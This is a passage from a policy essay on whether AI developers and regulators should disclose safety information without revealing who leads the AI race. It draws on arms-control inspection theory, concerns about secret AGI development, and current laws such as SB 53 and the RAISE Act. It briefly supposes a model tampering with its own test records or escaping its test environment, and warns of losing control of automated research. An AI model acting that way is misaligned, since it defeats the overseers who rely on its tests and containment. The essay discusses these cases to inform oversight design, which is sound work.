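The race models add a second reason not to reveal a narrow lead, beyond the risk of sabotage. Both sides would learn that a little less caution could decide the race. When the lead is wide, the leader has room to take precautions and the laggard has little reason to give up its own. But regulators can't withhold only the narrow gaps, because both sides would then infer from silence that the gap is narrow.

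A leader could also make itself less of a target by releasing its methods. Bostrom expects the release of algorithms and code to bring competitors closer together, so that any remaining lead would come mainly from differences in computing power and data. There would then be less reason to target any one project, but no project would have six months to spare for safety work.

### Inspections that help an attacker

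Governments negotiating arms control have faced a similar problem for a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so often fail to limit their weapons when an agreement would save both sides money. A state could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors confirm that it was complying, but they argue that states often refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy attack.

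In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Leaving out the discount for waiting one period, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

A state's attempt to arm secretly has a chance λ of succeeding within one period, and the other state has a chance τ of detecting an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most the other state can offer for compliance and withdraw as punishment, *G* is the gain from successful arming compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. With invented values of 20 per cent for λ, 60 for *S*, 200 for *G* and 4 for *k*, the state complies only if τ is at least 50 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

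The security requirement also sets a maximum for τ, the share of cheating attempts detected. Inspections that detect more cheating may also reveal more about where a state's forces are and how to beat them, until the monitoring side would rather attack than keep the agreement. If that happens once τ exceeds 70 per cent, inspections that detect between 50 and 70 per cent of attempts will satisfy both sides. If it happens once τ exceeds 40 per cent, no agreement with inspections is possible, because τ must be at least 50 per cent. But if satellites can already detect half of all attempts, the states don't need inspectors.

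In the model, inspections don't have to be perfect, and if they reveal nothing of military use, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

The main historical case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing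 to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would have been avoided without this conflict between transparency and security. That is a strong claim about a war with several causes, but there is good evidence that inspections threatened Saddam's survival, and that threat explains why a government with no weapons of mass destruction would behave as if it had them.

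Inspections can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. But it accepted limits on large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and newspapers could track them. A trailing AI company may have a similar reason to refuse inspections, since they could reveal to its investors how far behind it is.

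The negotiations over medium-range missiles in the 1980s suggest a way to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors learn. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The treaty that followed used narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both sides accepted that these inspections might miss some cheating.

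AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a military capability closely resembles a civilian one, and a data centre may look the same whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states also don't want to give up a technology's civilian uses to limit its military ones. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes a security problem that fits AI well, which is that information gathered to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

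As one remedy, Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. An AI inspectorate could work the same way, seeing test results and computer records but telling rivals only whether each project had kept to the agreement. Both sides would have to trust that it was impartial and could keep secrets.

Whether rivals reach an agreement depends on more than inspection. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

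### The dangers of developing AI in secret

A company that hides its progress from saboteurs also hides it from people who could find mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, considers a company that builds AI as good as the best human experts at every mental task and keeps it secret while using it to automate further research. He estimates that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears, and expects them to extend that delay because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition, and enemies at home and abroad who might shut the project down or slow it.

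In that situation, a few dozen people would have to check whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably believe, wrongly, that they had the system under control. If they did control it, they would have more power over everyone else than any group has had before.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, makes a related case about companies using their most capable models internally. It warns that people could lose control of automated AI research without anyone outside noticing, and that a company could gain great power without the usual checks.

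Bostrom earlier gave reasons to involve outsiders. Developers get frequent and objective feedback on what their systems can do but much less on whether those systems are safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside researchers may also care more about the public benefit than employees do.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

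If he is right, secrecy keeps information from the people who might improve safety but not from the state most able to attack. But his point applies better to Chinese intelligence than to rival American companies, which probably spy on one another less effectively. A government that learns of a lead from spies may also be less sure of it than one that reads it in an official report. As in the earlier example of sabotage on suspicion, that doubt could protect the leader or lead the government to attack a project that isn't ahead.

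Kokotajlo's proposals vary in how much they would expose a leader. He wants companies to publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that their systems aren't endangering the public, and to let employees criticise it openly. He also wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to the models a company uses internally. Once a company's AI reaches certain scores, he wants the company to publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability. Publishing these results would come close to identifying the leader, while a safety case could omit most of them.

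### Which disclosures help safety without showing who leads

A company or regulator deciding what to publish can ask whether the information helps other people make AI safer and whether it reveals the project's position in the race.

| Disclosure | Does it help safety? | Does it reveal position? | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes, others can check for the same fault | Usually little | Regulators and other developers; later the public |
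| Safety methods | Yes, others can use them | Usually little | The public |
| Risk assessments | Yes, outsiders can find errors | Partly, if they describe unreleased models | A summary for the public, the full text for evaluators |
| Capability results | Yes, for planning and oversight | Yes | Evaluators, who can report whether a model has crossed a threshold |
| Measures of internal automation | Yes, as an early warning | Yes, including private leads | Regulators, in confidence |
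| Site details | Only for verification and security checks | Partly, by showing the scale of computing | Inspectors |

Safety methods are the easiest kind of progress to disclose. Bostrom judges openness about them "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. A technique for detecting deception is useful to a company that is behind, and a saboteur learns little from it. A method designed for one unreleased system is an exception, because it might show how that system works.

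An incident report can usually leave out the facts that matter to a saboteur. Suppose a model tampers with the records of its own test. Other companies need to know how it gained access and what stopped it, but they don't need to know its score on a research benchmark. But if only a very advanced model could have done it, even a short account reveals that someone has such a model. The regulator might then remove the company's name or delay publication, but these measures have the same weaknesses as the anonymous and delayed standings described earlier.

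It is harder to judge whether projects should disclose capability results and measures of automation. Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, and that they would need to know about plans and capabilities rather than code. But a saboteur would use the same information to find the leader. Bostrom notes that this openness could also make racing worse in some models, and that it would show a government where to intervene if it wanted to take over the leading project.

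Reporting only whether a model has crossed a threshold would, like the missile sensor, reveal less than the full results. This works best for thresholds that several companies have already crossed. When only one company has crossed the highest threshold, a public "yes" identifies the leader, which is also when regulators most need to know. Answers about such thresholds have to go to someone who can act on them without passing them on.

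The two tests aren't enough for site details. Disclosing the location of a building's power supply reveals almost nothing about who leads, but it shows an attacker how to do the damage. A rule meant to protect the leader should therefore also prevent the disclosure of information that makes an attack easier, whoever the target is.

### What existing channels reveal

Laws and voluntary commitments already send different kinds of information to different people.

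| Channel | Who receives the information | What they receive | What a leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public | Safety frameworks, and reports on new models when companies deploy them | Little beyond the release itself |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Signs of a private lead |
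| New York's RAISE Act | A state office | Reports of safety incidents | Capabilities involved in an incident |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Safety frameworks, detailed reports on models, and serious incidents | Detailed results close to a model's release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators | Whatever access the company grants | Unreleased capabilities and methods |
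| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Notices of incidents, and whatever else they agree to discuss | Whatever either side tells the other |

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, separates public from confidential information roughly as the two tests suggest. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they deploy a new frontier model. They may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The redactions themselves can reveal a little, because a reader who sees that a company redacted a passage for national security may suspect that it has something to hide.

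Large developers send more sensitive information to the Office of Emergency Services, including summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests and requires the office to restrict access to the internal-use summaries. From 2027, the office must anonymise and aggregate the information in its annual report on incidents.

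The internal-use summaries cover models that the public can't see, which makes them both valuable for safety and worth stealing. A spy in the state office could use them to compare all the large developers at once, which a spy inside one company could not do. The summaries would still be useful to the office without exact scores or measures of automation, and leaving those details out would make a theft less damaging.

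New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026). A shorter deadline helps other developers only if the state passes on the warning. An early report may also contain more than a later one, because the company has had less time to work out which details matter. Under the Act, a second state office will hold accounts of the same incidents, which gives thieves another target.

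Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model they bring to market. They publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out sensitive information. Because the model report comes around the time of release, a leak would usually reveal a lead only slightly sooner than the release would. The report is therefore less dangerous than a regular report on internal models, but also less useful as an early warning.

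Embedded evaluators could see more than any of these offices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies, and committed his own company to doing so whatever the others did. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can check a company's claims about its unreleased models, which helps with the problem Kokotajlo describes. How much this improves safety will depend on whether they can tell a regulator or the public when they find a serious danger.

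Under the arrangement, some people would also know which developer leads. An evaluator who worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI could compare their best internal models, and might accidentally reveal which was ahead, for instance by seeming unsurprised at a rival's announcement. Separate teams would reduce this risk, but someone would still have to make sure that they applied the same standard. The teams could agree on the tests in advance and exchange only their verdicts.

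Safety disclosure is most difficult between the United States and China, because each government may have both a reason to sabotage the other's projects and the means to do it. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The incident channel could be useful without revealing either side's position in the race. If an American model escaped its test environment by exploiting a flaw in common software, China could fix that flaw in its own systems without knowing which company built the model or how well it did on other tests.

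Agreeing to limit development would require more disclosure, since each side would want proof that the other had stopped. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to fail in this situation unless someone can design them to reveal very little else. For now, the two governments could exchange safety methods and incident warnings, and wait to compare their best models until they have a monitor that both trust.
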